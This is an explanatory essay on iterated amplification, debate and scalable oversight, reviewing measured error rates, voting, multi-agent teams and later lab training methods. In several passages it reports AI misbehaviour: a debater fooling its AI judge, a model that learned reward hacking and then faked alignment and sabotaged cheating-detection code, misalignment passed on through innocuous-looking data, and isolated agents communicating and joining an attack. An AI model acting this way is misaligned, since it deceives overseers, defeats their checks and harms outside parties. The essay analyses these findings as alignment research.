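Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model called Alice to solve competition mathematics problems for rewards from an AI judge. Without an opponent, Alice learned to fool the judge, so her rewards kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. Adding a critic, Bob, recovered about 45 per cent of the gap between that peak and the best accuracy from training on the correct answers. But Bob also learned to write in bold and capital letters about catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early trials with no limit on the length of his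 visible criticism, accuracy collapsed. Bob's claims of irrefutable flaws resemble the other half of the obfuscation problem, in which a dishonest debater insists that a sound argument must contain a fatal mistake.

Pfau proposed a test that comes closer to the open question of how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem, and the judge has to decide, without seeing it, whether the proof uses some other theorem. A dishonest debater can offer a different proof that is also correct, so checking correctness won't settle the question. The honest debater has to argue from what makes a proof natural or clear, and Pfau wasn't sure what independent evidence for that would look like.

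## Measured errors and costs in long chains and teams of models

Obfuscated arguments are dangerous because nobody can find the mistake. Christiano had earlier warned about ordinary mistakes, which anyone could spot but which accumulate as more steps feed into an answer. In 2016 he had no measured error rates to use in his calculations. Language models now carry out long chains of steps, and companies run teams of them, so researchers can measure both the errors and the costs. None of these systems is iterated amplification, because nobody trained a model to reproduce the team's answers.

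### Adding up a long list

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, tested how long a model can follow simple instructions before it goes wrong. They gave each model a dictionary in which common five-letter words stood for whole numbers between −99 and 99. In each turn, the model received one word and had to look up its number and add it to a running total. The model needed no plan of its own and no outside knowledge, so a wrong total meant it had failed to carry out the steps.

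Suppose a model gets each step right with probability p, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. The number of steps it can complete with probability s is then

H = ln s / ln p.

A model that gets each step right 99 per cent of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps without an error. At 99.9 per cent, it has an even chance of completing 693. This arithmetic had worried Christiano, but Sinha and colleagues draw the optimistic conclusion that a gain in accuracy too small to notice in a short test can make a model capable of tasks ten times as long.

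The models did worse than this formula suggests. Sinha and colleagues tested the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and had them answer without writing out any reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first step, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. A constant error rate would have to be above 4.5 per cent per turn to produce that result. The researchers also scored each turn separately, counting it as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even when that total was already wrong. Accuracy on this measure also fell as the run went on.

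To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones that contained a chosen share of mistakes, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with a fully correct history, accuracy was lower than at the start, so length alone reduced it. Adding mistakes to the history lowered it further, an effect they call self-conditioning. Models with more than 200 billion parameters handled 100 turns of correct history almost perfectly, but earlier mistakes still made them less accurate. Self-conditioning, which Christiano's arithmetic did not include, is worse than what happened to the 41 relay players who inherited one faulty line of code, because an old mistake also makes new ones more likely.

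Two remedies worked. Qwen3 models that reason at length before each answer were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever the history contained, even if every earlier answer was wrong. Deleting older turns from the context also helped models that don't reason this way. That counts in favour of factored cognition, since each worker in a tree starts without the others' mistakes. But deletion does no harm in this task only because the latest total contains everything the model needs for the next step. Telling models to recheck their earlier totals worked less well. The Gemma3 models filled up their context with the checking, and the Qwen3 reasoning models sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

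Reasoning also let models handle far more steps in a single answer. Even the largest models tested could not reliably add more than six numbers at once without reasoning. When models could reason and had to be right at least 80 per cent of the time, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers, Claude Sonnet 4 could add 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could add 120. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it made about one mistake in 10,000 steps. At that rate, a tree of 1,111 workers would give the right answer about 89 per cent of the time without voting, instead of almost never.

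That is a large improvement, but looking up a number and adding it is much easier than a typical subquestion about a transit system. Sinha and colleagues also read an existing collection of failed runs from three more realistic tests of AI agents (models that use tools over many steps). They judged that 20 to 48 per cent of the failures, depending on the test, resembled self-conditioning. They warn that which step in such a run was wrong is often a matter of opinion.

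### A million moves without a mistake

Christiano's remedy for accumulating errors was to have several copies vote on each step. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. This takes at least 2ᴰ − 1 moves with D disks, or 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks. In earlier tests, models that had to write out the whole solution succeeded with five or six disks, but their success rate dropped to zero as more disks were added.

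Meyerson and colleagues gave each move to a separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small and cheap model. Each call receives the previous move, the current position and a fixed strategy. Under this strategy, if the previous move did not involve the smallest disk, the model moves that disk one peg clockwise. Otherwise it makes the only legal move that leaves the smallest disk in place. The model replies with its move and the resulting position, and the program passes both to the next call.

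For every move, the program collects answers until one of them is k votes ahead of every other. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers are the same, the right one wins with probability

pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ).

The model made roughly one mistake in 1,000 moves, and the researchers required a lead of three votes (k = 3). At that error rate, a wrong answer would win about once in a billion moves, so the whole puzzle would fail about 0.1 per cent of the time. At one mistake in 100 moves, the same rule would fail on about two puzzles in three, and requiring a lead of four votes would cut this to about 1 per cent. In the actual run, all 1,048,575 moves were correct.

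The run needed at least three answers per move, or more than 3.1 million calls. Longer tasks need few extra votes, because the necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps. By the paper's formula, a ten-disk puzzle of 1,023 moves needs a lead of two votes for a 95 per cent chance of success, and a task a thousand times longer needs a lead of three. Having each call make more moves between votes raises the cost sharply. At 10,000 moves per call, complete answers almost never match, and a usable vote costs about 22,000 times as much per move.

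Sinha and colleagues had also tried majority voting, with a 12-billion-parameter Gemma3 model on the running total, but it helped only slightly. The difference has at least two likely causes. Sinha and colleagues' voters answered without reasoning, whereas GPT-4.1-mini usually worked through the position before choosing a move. Their voters also shared one long history, while each of Meyerson and colleagues' voters saw only the current position and the last move.

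The Towers of Hanoi is close to the best possible case for this method. People supplied the strategy and the size of each step. Under that strategy, every move has exactly one right answer, so a program can count votes by checking whether answers match. Christiano expected voting to fail on questions with many good answers, but this puzzle has no such questions. A list of the disks on each peg contains everything the next worker needs, which would not be true of a summary of a novel. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the error rate beforehand on a sample of moves.

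Meyerson and colleagues acknowledge that they tested the ability to carry out a plan, not to think of one. They leave open whether there are important problems that nobody can split into small enough steps, or that would take too much computation to split. In a preliminary experiment, they let GPT-4.1-mini split up multiplications itself, with votes on the proposed splits as well as the answers. It scored 100 per cent on five-digit numbers and about 95 per cent on six-digit numbers. This experiment is closer to factored cognition, although schools teach a standard way to split up a multiplication.

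### Copies that make the same mistake

Voting also requires the voters to make different mistakes. In an early test on the Towers of Hanoi, Meyerson and colleagues ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled moves, and no move went wrong both times. In the full run, the model made about one mistake in 1,000, so by chance the first two votes should both have been wrong on only one or two moves. The number was much higher until the researchers discarded badly formatted or very long answers. In answers longer than about 700 tokens, the model's reasoning was usually confused, and about 10 per cent of those answers were wrong.

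Move 10,241 took 18 votes to settle. In two of the published wrong answers, the model mistook disk 14, at the bottom of a peg, for the top disk, and so moved disk 13 on to that peg. The program counted these as votes for two different answers because they listed the resulting position differently. This was lucky, since two votes for the same wrong answer would have been harder to outvote. For a task of this length to succeed even half the time, a wrong answer can win on no more than about one move in 1.5 million.

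*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) gives a reason to doubt that using different models as voters makes their mistakes more varied. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On a question with one right and three wrong options, two models that picked wrong options at random would agree a third of the time. Real models agreed substantially more often when they shared a developer or underlying architecture, and also when they were individually more accurate. Some of the agreement may come from the questions, because one wrong option is often more tempting than the rest.

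Amplification would use copies of a single model, which have more in common than two models from one company. If the pattern for accurate models also holds from one round of training to the next, all the copies will increasingly share the mistakes that remain after many rounds. Nobody has measured this, since it would require running the loop. The readers who doubted in 2019 that identical agents could usefully vote were right that shared mistakes are a danger, but in the Hanoi run, where the steps were very easy, copies of one model differed enough for voting to work.

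### When a team beats one agent

Most teams of models divide a larger job between members, as H does in the amplification step, rather than repeating the same small job, as voting does. In *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) compared a single agent with four ways of organising such a team. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks, for a total of 260 combinations. They gave every arrangement the same tools and instructions and matched the total amount of reasoning, so each member of a team could reason less than an agent working alone.

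In an independent team, the members work separately and a final step joins their outputs without checking them. A centralised team has a coordinator that hands out work and checks the results. In a decentralised team, the members debate until they agree. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between members. The table gives the average score of a single agent and how much higher or lower two kinds of team scored.

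| Task set | Kind of work | One agent | Independent team | Centralised team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −11% | −1% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Finding information on the web | 31.8% | −35% | 0% |
| PlanCraft | Making objects in *Minecraft* | 56.8% | −70% | −50% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 52.2% | −15% | −3% |
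| Terminal-Bench | Command-line work | 34.4% | +2% | −19% |

Decentralised teams beat a single agent by 9 per cent on web searches and 6 per cent on office tasks, and did better than centralised teams on both. Averaged over all tasks and kinds of team, teams did 0.3 per cent worse than a single agent. The software and command-line results rest on only 20 tasks per combination, so the smaller differences there are weak evidence.

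Financial analysis divides well because one member can read company filings while another follows the news and a third looks at operations. Making a wall in *Minecraft* does not divide well, because a single agent only has to look up the recipe, place the stone and craft the wall. The centralised team assigned one member to look up the recipe and another to check the inventory, which everyone could already see, and only the third member did anything necessary. These results support both Wentworth and his critics, since the models divided some work well but far from all of it.

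Kim and colleagues also report that teams stop helping once a single agent can solve about 45 per cent of the tasks. That would be a serious problem for amplification, because the team has to outperform a model that keeps improving. The evidence for this threshold is weaker than they suggest. In their statistical model, the effect was no longer clearly significant once they allowed for the data coming from only six sets of tasks. Decentralised teams also did slightly better than a single agent on office tasks, where the single agent already solved 63 per cent.

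Holding the amount of reasoning equal makes this test harder than the one amplification has to pass. An amplified team is allowed to be inefficient, and a team that loses with an equal amount of reasoning might win with five times as much.

### How errors spread in a team

Kim and colleagues looked for the effects of mistakes in the records of each run as well as in the final scores.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Error figure from the records |
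|---|---|---|---|
| One agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |

The figure of 17.2 estimates the extra work that failures of coordination caused, not how much more often independent teams gave wrong answers. Those teams failed on 63 per cent of tasks, compared with 53 per cent for one agent, or about 1.2 times as often. Once the researchers took other features of the teams into account, the error figure did not significantly predict performance. The ranking still makes sense, because an independent team has no agent to catch a mistake before it reaches the final answer.

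A coordinator was especially useful against lost context. Kim and colleagues counted how often an agent failed to use a fact that the run had already established. The rate was between 16 and 25 per cent for single agents and 24 per cent for independent teams, but only 8 per cent for centralised teams. This is some evidence against the strongest form of Wei Dai's objection, that splitting a task must lose context. But the coordinator could read the members' reports and give out more work, so these workers were less isolated than the ones he had in mind. In hybrid teams, members misread messages, clashed over who should do what, or lost track of the shared state of the task in 12 per cent of cases.

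The number of turns also grew roughly as the number of agents to the power 1.7, so doubling a team more than tripled its turns. With a fixed budget, members of teams larger than three or four had too little room to reason. The largest teams had nine members, and one of the two models in that test, Gemini 2.0 Flash, did best with seven. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports a similar limit for teams that build web applications. Token use per agent was lowest at about eight agents and then rose, while the team's total use kept growing.

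These limits do not apply directly to HCH. Each worker receives one question from the person above them and returns one answer, and the workers never hold a group discussion, so the number of messages grows only in proportion to the number of workers. The measurements are more relevant to the 2018 paper's comparison with human organisations.

### Anthropic's research teams

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a team of models used in a commercial product. A lead agent divides each request into searches and starts several subagents, usually three to five, which search in parallel and report back. The lead agent then decides whether to search further. With Claude Opus 4 as the leader and Claude Sonnet 4 models as subagents, the team scored 90.2 per cent higher than Opus 4 alone on Anthropic's own test of research tasks. One task was to name every board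 member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team split the companies among its subagents, while the single agent ran its searches one at a time and failed.

Anthropic chose the test and sells the product, so other organisations' results deserve more weight. The team also used far more computation. Anthropic reports that an agent uses about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat, and a team about 15 times as many. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information, differences in token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance. Much of the team's advantage may therefore come from using more tokens, and a single agent allowed as many might close part of the gap.

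The early versions failed in ways that resembled the failures in Ought's relay experiments. When the lead agent gave an instruction as short as "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent investigated the car industry's chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025. For some simple questions the lead agent started 50 subagents. The developers improved the system by writing better instructions, which now give each subagent a goal, a format for its answer, advice on sources and tools, and a clear boundary to its task. The lead agent also has rules for how many subagents to use for a question. These instructions and rules resemble the manual that William Saunders had proposed, and the developers revised them by watching what went wrong, as Ought did with its debugging loop.

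Anthropic also says that some work suited its teams of agents badly in 2025, including tasks in which every agent needs the same context or one agent's work depends heavily on another's. It puts most programming in this group. Kim and colleagues' results are consistent with this, since none of their four kinds of team beat a single agent at fixing software. The engineer who replied to Wentworth had described the same difficulty in human teams.

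### Cost multiples and the 2018 thresholds

None of these overheads is near the millionfold slowdown that Yudkowsky feared. The Hanoi run used a little over three times as many calls as a single pass through the puzzle. Kim and colleagues' teams took between 1.6 and 6.2 times as many turns as a single agent, and a centralised team used about three times as many tokens per success as a single agent did. Anthropic's teams used 15 times as many tokens as a chat, but only about four times as many as a single agent. Only the 15-fold figure exceeds Christiano's limit of ten, and it is still below the factor of about 20 at which Yudkowsky would have become interested.

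The two men, however, wanted to know whether a developer who trains AI safely could keep up with one who doesn't, while these figures measure the cost of using a finished system. A distilled model would spare its users the cost of running the team, but its developer would have to pay that cost for every training example. A careless competitor can also use teams, so the safe developer's disadvantage may be smaller than the multiples suggest. The measurements remove one reason to expect an enormous slowdown, but they do not include the work of checking a powerful model for hidden aims, which was the source of Yudkowsky's largest numbers.

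A low multiple also doesn't help if the team gives worse answers. Kim and colleagues' centralised teams averaged nearly four times as many turns as one agent and solved slightly fewer of the software tasks. A model trained to imitate such a team would get slightly worse at fixing software.

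## What laboratories trained instead, and whether the alignment objections were tested

The companies that run such teams have not reported training a leading model on the teams' answers round after round, as iterated amplification requires. They disclose little about how they train their best models, so some may have used parts of the method without saying so. The training methods they have described get their signal in other ways, which removed much of the immediate need to split hard questions into easier ones.

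### Human judgments, AI judgments and automatic checks

In 2018 Christiano and colleagues called tasks "beyond human" if neither an algorithm nor a person could provide the training signal. They knew of no general method for such tasks, and proposed amplification for them. They also distinguished supervised learning, in which a model copies correct outputs, from reinforcement learning, in which it tries outputs and learns to repeat those that score well. Most machine learning at the time was either supervised learning from human labels or reinforcement learning from a scripted score, and reinforcement learning from human judgments was just beginning.

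| Source of the signal | Examples from 2018 | What laboratories later used |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic | Learning data structures, playing games | Reinforcement learning on mathematics and programming problems that a program can check |
| Human | Classifying images, driving well | Comparisons made by people, and later by models that follow written instructions |
| Beyond human | Long-term prediction, designing a transit system | No established method; developers seem to rely on what models learn from easier tasks |

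Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method OpenAI used for its book summaries, in which a reward model learns from people's comparisons to give each output a score r. Training adjusts the scores until the formula

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

fits the comparisons as well as possible. If A scores two points more than B, for example, the model predicts that people will prefer A 88 per cent of the time. The language model then learns to write outputs that score well, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting point. People only have to judge answers, and the reward model extends their judgments to outputs that nobody has read.

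Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) worked better than some of its developers had expected. In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike of OpenAI recalls thinking it reasonably likely that the first experiments with human preferences would fail. For InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, RLHF raised people's preference scores as much as a more than 100-fold increase in model size would have. Leike would have been amazed by the equivalent of a fivefold increase. The project used about 50,000 comparisons and 300,000 training episodes, few enough that people could have labelled every episode by hand. Labellers could judge most of the requests without help, so a team of copies of the model could have added little.

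AI feedback replaced some of the feedback from human judges. In constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model compares outputs according to written principles, and its preferences help train the reward model. Unlike the model that stood in for H in the 2018 experiments, the judging model normally reads the whole exchange without splitting the task into subquestions.

Automatic checking moved many difficult tasks into the algorithmic category. For its R1 models, released in January 2025, DeepSeek had a model write long reasoning and used a program to check the final answer. Suppose the model tries a problem 16 times and gets it right four times. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. DeepSeek's method subtracts the average from each reward and divides by the standard deviation, so a right answer counts for +1.73 and a wrong one for −0.58. Training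 then makes the reasoning behind the right answers more likely. On a competition mathematics test, accuracy rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

A model trained this way may well break a problem into parts as it reasons, but nobody has to tell it how or judge the parts. The checking program supplies the outside standard that amplification lacks, as the rules of Go did for AlphaGo Zero. It can't do this for a choice between two transit designs, because no program can determine which design would leave the city better off.

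### What pretraining supplied

The 2018 loop began with a model that answered at random and had to learn every ability from a person's decompositions. Modern language models first learn to predict enormous amounts of human text, a stage called pretraining. Leike describes how, a few years earlier, advanced AI had seemed likely to come from agents trained from scratch in games, which would know almost nothing about people. Developers would have had to teach these agents what people care about and also make them care about it. Language models instead come "preloaded with a lot of humanity's knowledge", and Leike found them surprisingly easy to train to behave more nicely.

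Christiano and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They wrote that on realistic tasks, predicting how a person splits questions might require a high-quality language model. But such a model already contains much of the knowledge that the tree of subquestions was supposed to produce.

Nobody needed to meet Yudkowsky's challenge to have one-day workers invent Hessian-free optimisation, because pretraining gave models such knowledge without short-lived workers having to build it up through messages. A language model can explain the method because people have written about it since its publication in 2010, so a good explanation shows that the model learned the idea from existing text. Even a model's discovery of a new training method wouldn't settle the dispute, because the model would be drawing on everything it learned in pretraining and could keep a long line of reasoning in context.

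In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (2018), Yudkowsky's overall complaint was that he could see no single, consistent way of setting all the scheme's variables that would make it work. Whenever Christiano answered one objection, he seemed to make another difficulty worse. Pretraining is a good example. It solves the problem of weak workers, but Christiano's safety argument relied on starting with agents too weak to contain harmful optimisation and checking each gain in ability as it came. A pretrained model has gained most of its abilities before the first amplification step, and no overseer has followed how it gained them.

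### Facts that a tree can't recover

Christiano gave this gap as one of his main reasons for changing the scheme. On Filan's podcast in 2021, he used the example of asking how tall the Eiffel Tower is. Somebody has to go and look, or read what others found, because the question doesn't break down into simpler ones that can be answered by thinking. Training builds a vast number of such facts into a neural network, and a team meant to oversee the network needs a way to access them.

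Workers who had all the training data could in principle reach the same conclusions. For example, a model might learn from a billion French sentences and their translations that *avocat* usually means "lawyer" and sometimes "avocado". A tree of workers could learn this too by repeatedly splitting the sentences in half, counting each meaning in the smallest groups, and adding up the counts. But in iterated amplification, copies of the model answer the subquestions, such as how often *avocat* means "avocado" in the first half of the training data. The model can't give that count because it learned the pattern without keeping the evidence. Christiano later explained that a model can't memorise all these intermediate results, and that recomputing them for every question would take too much computation.

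A task therefore has to split into pieces that the current model can do, which is a stricter condition than factored cognition suggests. Christiano thought that learning could be split into pieces, but not into ones the current model could do. Search does not have this problem, because a large enough group can try many answers until somebody recognises a good one.

His proposed repair was imitative generalization. The developer looks for a set of notes z, written in human language, that makes the following sum as large as possible:

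log P(z) + Σ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z).

P(z) is how plausible people find the notes before they see the data. P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z) is the probability that people with the notes would give to yᵢ, the correct answer to example xᵢ, and the sum runs over all the examples. For French, the notes might be a dictionary and a grammar. People then use the best notes to answer questions for which they have no correct answers. The notes could be far too long for anyone to read, so people would still need something like amplification or debate to use them.

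When a newcomer who had read about imitative generalization asked *Is Iterated Amplification still a current alignment paradigm that's being pursued?*, Christiano answered that he still considered it a plausible way to train superhuman systems, but he named two limits. First, an amplification tree can't reach some knowledge. Second, he now believed that the models' abilities limited the tree's size, though he still thought it could be arbitrarily large compared with the human overseer. Obfuscated arguments had shown that size was a problem for debate as well. Both limits had led him to imitative generalization, which he saw as continuous with amplification and subject to basically the same ceiling, HCH. He said that imitative generalization also failed in some cases, and that he was now looking for the hardest ones.

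He had touched on some of these problems before 2018, without knowing whether they called for small changes or a new algorithm. Until the middle of 2017, he thought something like iterated amplification might work without many big changes. By early 2018, several months before he and his colleagues published their training experiments, he thought it needed more fundamental ingredients. He later thought the limit on large trees should have been obvious, but so many parts of the scheme might have been broken that he couldn't examine each one properly.

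Still, he denied that he had returned to theory because he had decided the algorithms weren't ready. He had left theory to help start applied work, and was returning for several reasons, one of which was probably a matter of taste. In *My research methodology* (2021), he wrote that it should be possible to keep a system from deceiving its developers and resisting correction, whatever the empirical facts about neural networks turn out to be. A method that meets this standard can't depend on models happening to generalise in a helpful way. Geoffrey Irving, his colleague at OpenAI, had worried less about the same problems, partly because he wanted something good enough to work in practice.

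At ARC, Christiano and colleagues focused on the mismatch between a model's variables and human concepts, and called the task of matching them ontology identification. The Eiffel Tower problem concerns facts that people would understand if told, but in ontology identification people may not understand even the terms in which the model represents the facts.

### OpenAI's reasons for a different scheme

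Leike, who took over from Christiano at OpenAI, preferred recursive reward modelling. In this method, a person judges a model's work with help from AI assistants, that judgment becomes the reward for training a better model, and the better model supplies the next assistants. Leike notes that some people call this a form of iterated amplification, with the assistants as the amplification step and RLHF as the distillation step. By this definition, OpenAI still planned to use iterated amplification. Most people use the term more narrowly, for training a model to imitate a team's answers, which OpenAI didn't plan to do.

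Judging by results gives the model more freedom. Suppose a model proposes an odd-looking bus timetable that it can't justify, and the buses then run better. Recursive reward modelling can reward that outcome, whereas an amplified team would have had to work out the timetable itself. Christiano accepted this advantage in his reply to the newcomer, but pointed out that the weaker assistants must keep a stronger model in check. If the model can overpower them with a plan that doesn't look dangerous beforehand, judging the results afterwards is too late.

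Leike's case rests largely on the claim that judging work is easier than doing it. He cites NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, where a paper takes perhaps 1,000 hours to write and four reviewers spend about 12 hours on it between them. Two separate committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77 per cent of the time. This is less impressive than it sounds, because two committees that each accepted a quarter of the papers at random would agree 62.5 per cent of the time, mostly by rejecting the same ones. Agreement also doesn't show that the committees were right. Leike grants that work designed to fool the reviewer may be much harder to judge, such as training code in which a malicious model has planted a flaw by controlling the random numbers.

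OpenAI obtained direct evidence by training models to criticise written answers. With the models' help, people found 50 per cent more flaws than they found alone, though the task was not hard for people and the models were not superhuman. OpenAI also compared how well a model could recognise a flawed answer with how well it could point out the flaw. A large gap would have suggested that the model could detect faults it wasn't reporting. The gap was surprisingly small, but it didn't shrink in larger models, which worried Leike.

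Leike answered Christiano's two objections mostly by setting a less demanding goal. If a model confidently predicts that its code will work but can't explain why, the overseers should throw the code away and use something slower that they can check. This could be a large disadvantage, but Leike wanted to build a system that would help with alignment research, and such a system doesn't have to compete in a market. Christiano's method did have to compete, so the same obstacle could be decisive for it but only a drawback for Leike's plan.

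### The question of 2024

In March 2024 Wei Dai pointed out that laboratories were starting to build systems whose work people could hardly oversee. Google's Gemini 1.5, for instance, could answer questions about more than a million tokens of text. Yet laboratories were not using scalable oversight, a general term for methods such as amplification and debate that help people supervise systems they can't easily judge. Google reported using RLHF for Gemini 1.5. Wei Dai saw a hopeful explanation, that RLHF might still work on tasks unlike those it was trained on, and a worrying one, that developers might have invested too little in methods that were perhaps unworkable or too costly.

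In one reply, a participant estimated how far ordinary methods could go. Suppose a model already trained on short texts needs only 1,000 human judgments to adapt to long ones. With a budget of $2 million, a laboratory could spend $2,000 on each judgment, which might buy ten hours of an experienced software engineer's time. If each judgment instead took one skilled employee five days, 100 employees would finish in 50 days. Nobody in the discussion knew whether 1,000 judgments would be enough, and the participant doubted that anyone was yet putting in so much effort. But if the estimate is roughly right, a laboratory can pay people to read even very long documents, and won't need to build a tree of workers until much later.

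The same person guessed that laboratories were in effect relying on generalisation, which would be a serious problem if a model were scheming against them. A participant who had worked on early RLHF for Gemini said that larger models exploited the reward model more, so the team had to keep collecting new preferences and retraining it. Others doubted that size was the cause, because the reward model grows along with the model it scores and earlier published research had found otherwise.

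One of the researchers who tested debate with Gemini 1.5 Pro that year also called training the "eventual use-case", in a passage quoted in the newsletter *AI 72: Denying the Future*. Developers would run debates during training, and users would then get a single answer from the trained model. The researchers hadn't yet worked out what the training would cost, but expected to be better able to estimate it in their next project.

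Brown-Cohen and Kenton have since trained models with debate, as have Guan and Hou, but only as research experiments. These studies show that researchers still take scalable oversight seriously, but not that a laboratory has trained a leading model with it. Laboratories do say openly that they use AI judges, so someone who counts every AI judge as scalable oversight could fairly say that it is already in use.

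### An obstacle or a cheaper route

The record supports both explanations, one for Christiano's theoretical work and the other for the laboratories. Christiano changed direction because, as he said himself, he found cases that amplification couldn't handle, and his later algorithms were attempts to handle them. The laboratories had no such reason, since none had run the loop on difficult real questions and seen it fail for lack of facts like the height of the Eiffel Tower. OpenAI came closest with its book summaries, but longer context windows later made splitting the books unnecessary.

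If somebody had solved Christiano's theoretical problem in 2018, OpenAI would probably still have trained InstructGPT with RLHF, because people could judge the answers and the comparisons were cheap to collect. If RLHF had worked badly, laboratories would have had a strong reason to try amplification, and might then have met the problem he had found. The cheaper methods therefore explain laboratory practice better than the theoretical obstacle does, at least for the years in which people could still judge most of what the models produced. The obstacle may still have been important, since the cheaper methods left developers with almost as few ways to train models on "beyond human" tasks as they had in 2018.

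### Traits that pass through distillation

Because laboratories took this route, the alignment objections of 2018 were never tested on the system they were about. Some later experiments are relevant to parts of that system. The most relevant concerns distillation, which in iterated amplification has to pass a team's good qualities on to the next model without adding bad ones.

In *Subliminal Learning* (July 2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write sequences of numbers. They removed anything that didn't fit the required format and trained a second model on the remaining sequences. The second model then named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60 per cent of the time, compared with 12 per cent before. Misalignment could pass between models in the same way. When the first model had become misaligned through training on insecure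 code, the second gave misaligned answers to almost 10 per cent of ordinary questions, even though the researchers had also removed numbers with sinister associations.

The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different starting points, and a little algebra suggests why. Let both start from weights w, and suppose that training moves the first by a small amount d. If J is the table of how much each output changes with each weight, the two models' outputs differ by about Jd. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the second model in the direction JᵀJd, where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns swapped. The part of that movement that lies along d is proportional to

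dᵀJᵀJd = |Jd|² ≥ 0.

This can't be negative, so copying the first model's outputs never moves the second model away from the first, whatever the outputs are about. The argument applies only to small steps, but the experiments show the effect can persist through much longer training.

Iterated amplification easily meets the condition of a shared starting point, because each new model learns from a team of closely related models. A person could read every answer in the training set and find nothing wrong, yet training on those answers could still pass on a trait of the previous model. This makes Yudkowsky's question about inexact imitation more pressing. But the algebra applies equally to good traits. If the first model were reliably corrigible, training a similar model to copy its outputs should tend to make that model more corrigible too.

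The experiment tested only part of the scheme. No person split a question or combined the answers, and the process ran for a single round. The researchers also put the bad trait into the first model on purpose, whereas Christiano hoped to begin with a model that had none. The experiment shows that reading the training data is not a sufficient safeguard, but it does not show whether a careful team would produce a harmful trait in the first place.

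### Reward hacking and groups of agents

In November 2025 Anthropic published evidence about the other way to train a model on a team's judgment, which is to use that judgment as the reward. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, such as making a test program report success without solving the problem. They then trained it on real tasks from Anthropic that allowed such cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded. It pretended to be aligned, cooperated with malicious requests, and sometimes tried to sabotage code meant to detect cheating.

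Ordinary RLHF on conversations made the model behave well in conversations, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. One remedy that worked was telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model kept cheating but became much less misaligned in other ways. Whether cheating led to misalignment in other situations apparently depended on how the model interpreted the cheating.

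Armstrong had worried that a model selected for producing plans that H accepts would learn to manipulate H. The Anthropic result makes this worry more serious, because a model that learns to fool its judge on one kind of task may become less trustworthy on others. But the judge in the experiment was a flawed program, and no team of assistants examined the work. The result also has little bearing on the imitative version of amplification that Christiano and his colleagues tested, because a model that imitates a team gets no reward for fooling anyone.

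The evidence about groups of agents comes from an accident during a security test. In August 2026 METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages, and that many of them had joined an attack on an outside company. This shows that setting agents up to work separately doesn't guarantee that they will, and a tree of restricted workers depends on that separation.

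What OpenAI's agents did doesn't show that well-meaning workers can cause harm as a group, because nobody had established that these agents were well-meaning. The agents also found a channel for talking about their task, whereas the copies in HCH only ask and answer questions. A pretrained model comes closer to imitating people, but it imitates millions of authors rather than one trusted person, and laboratories train it further for reward before they let it act as an agent.
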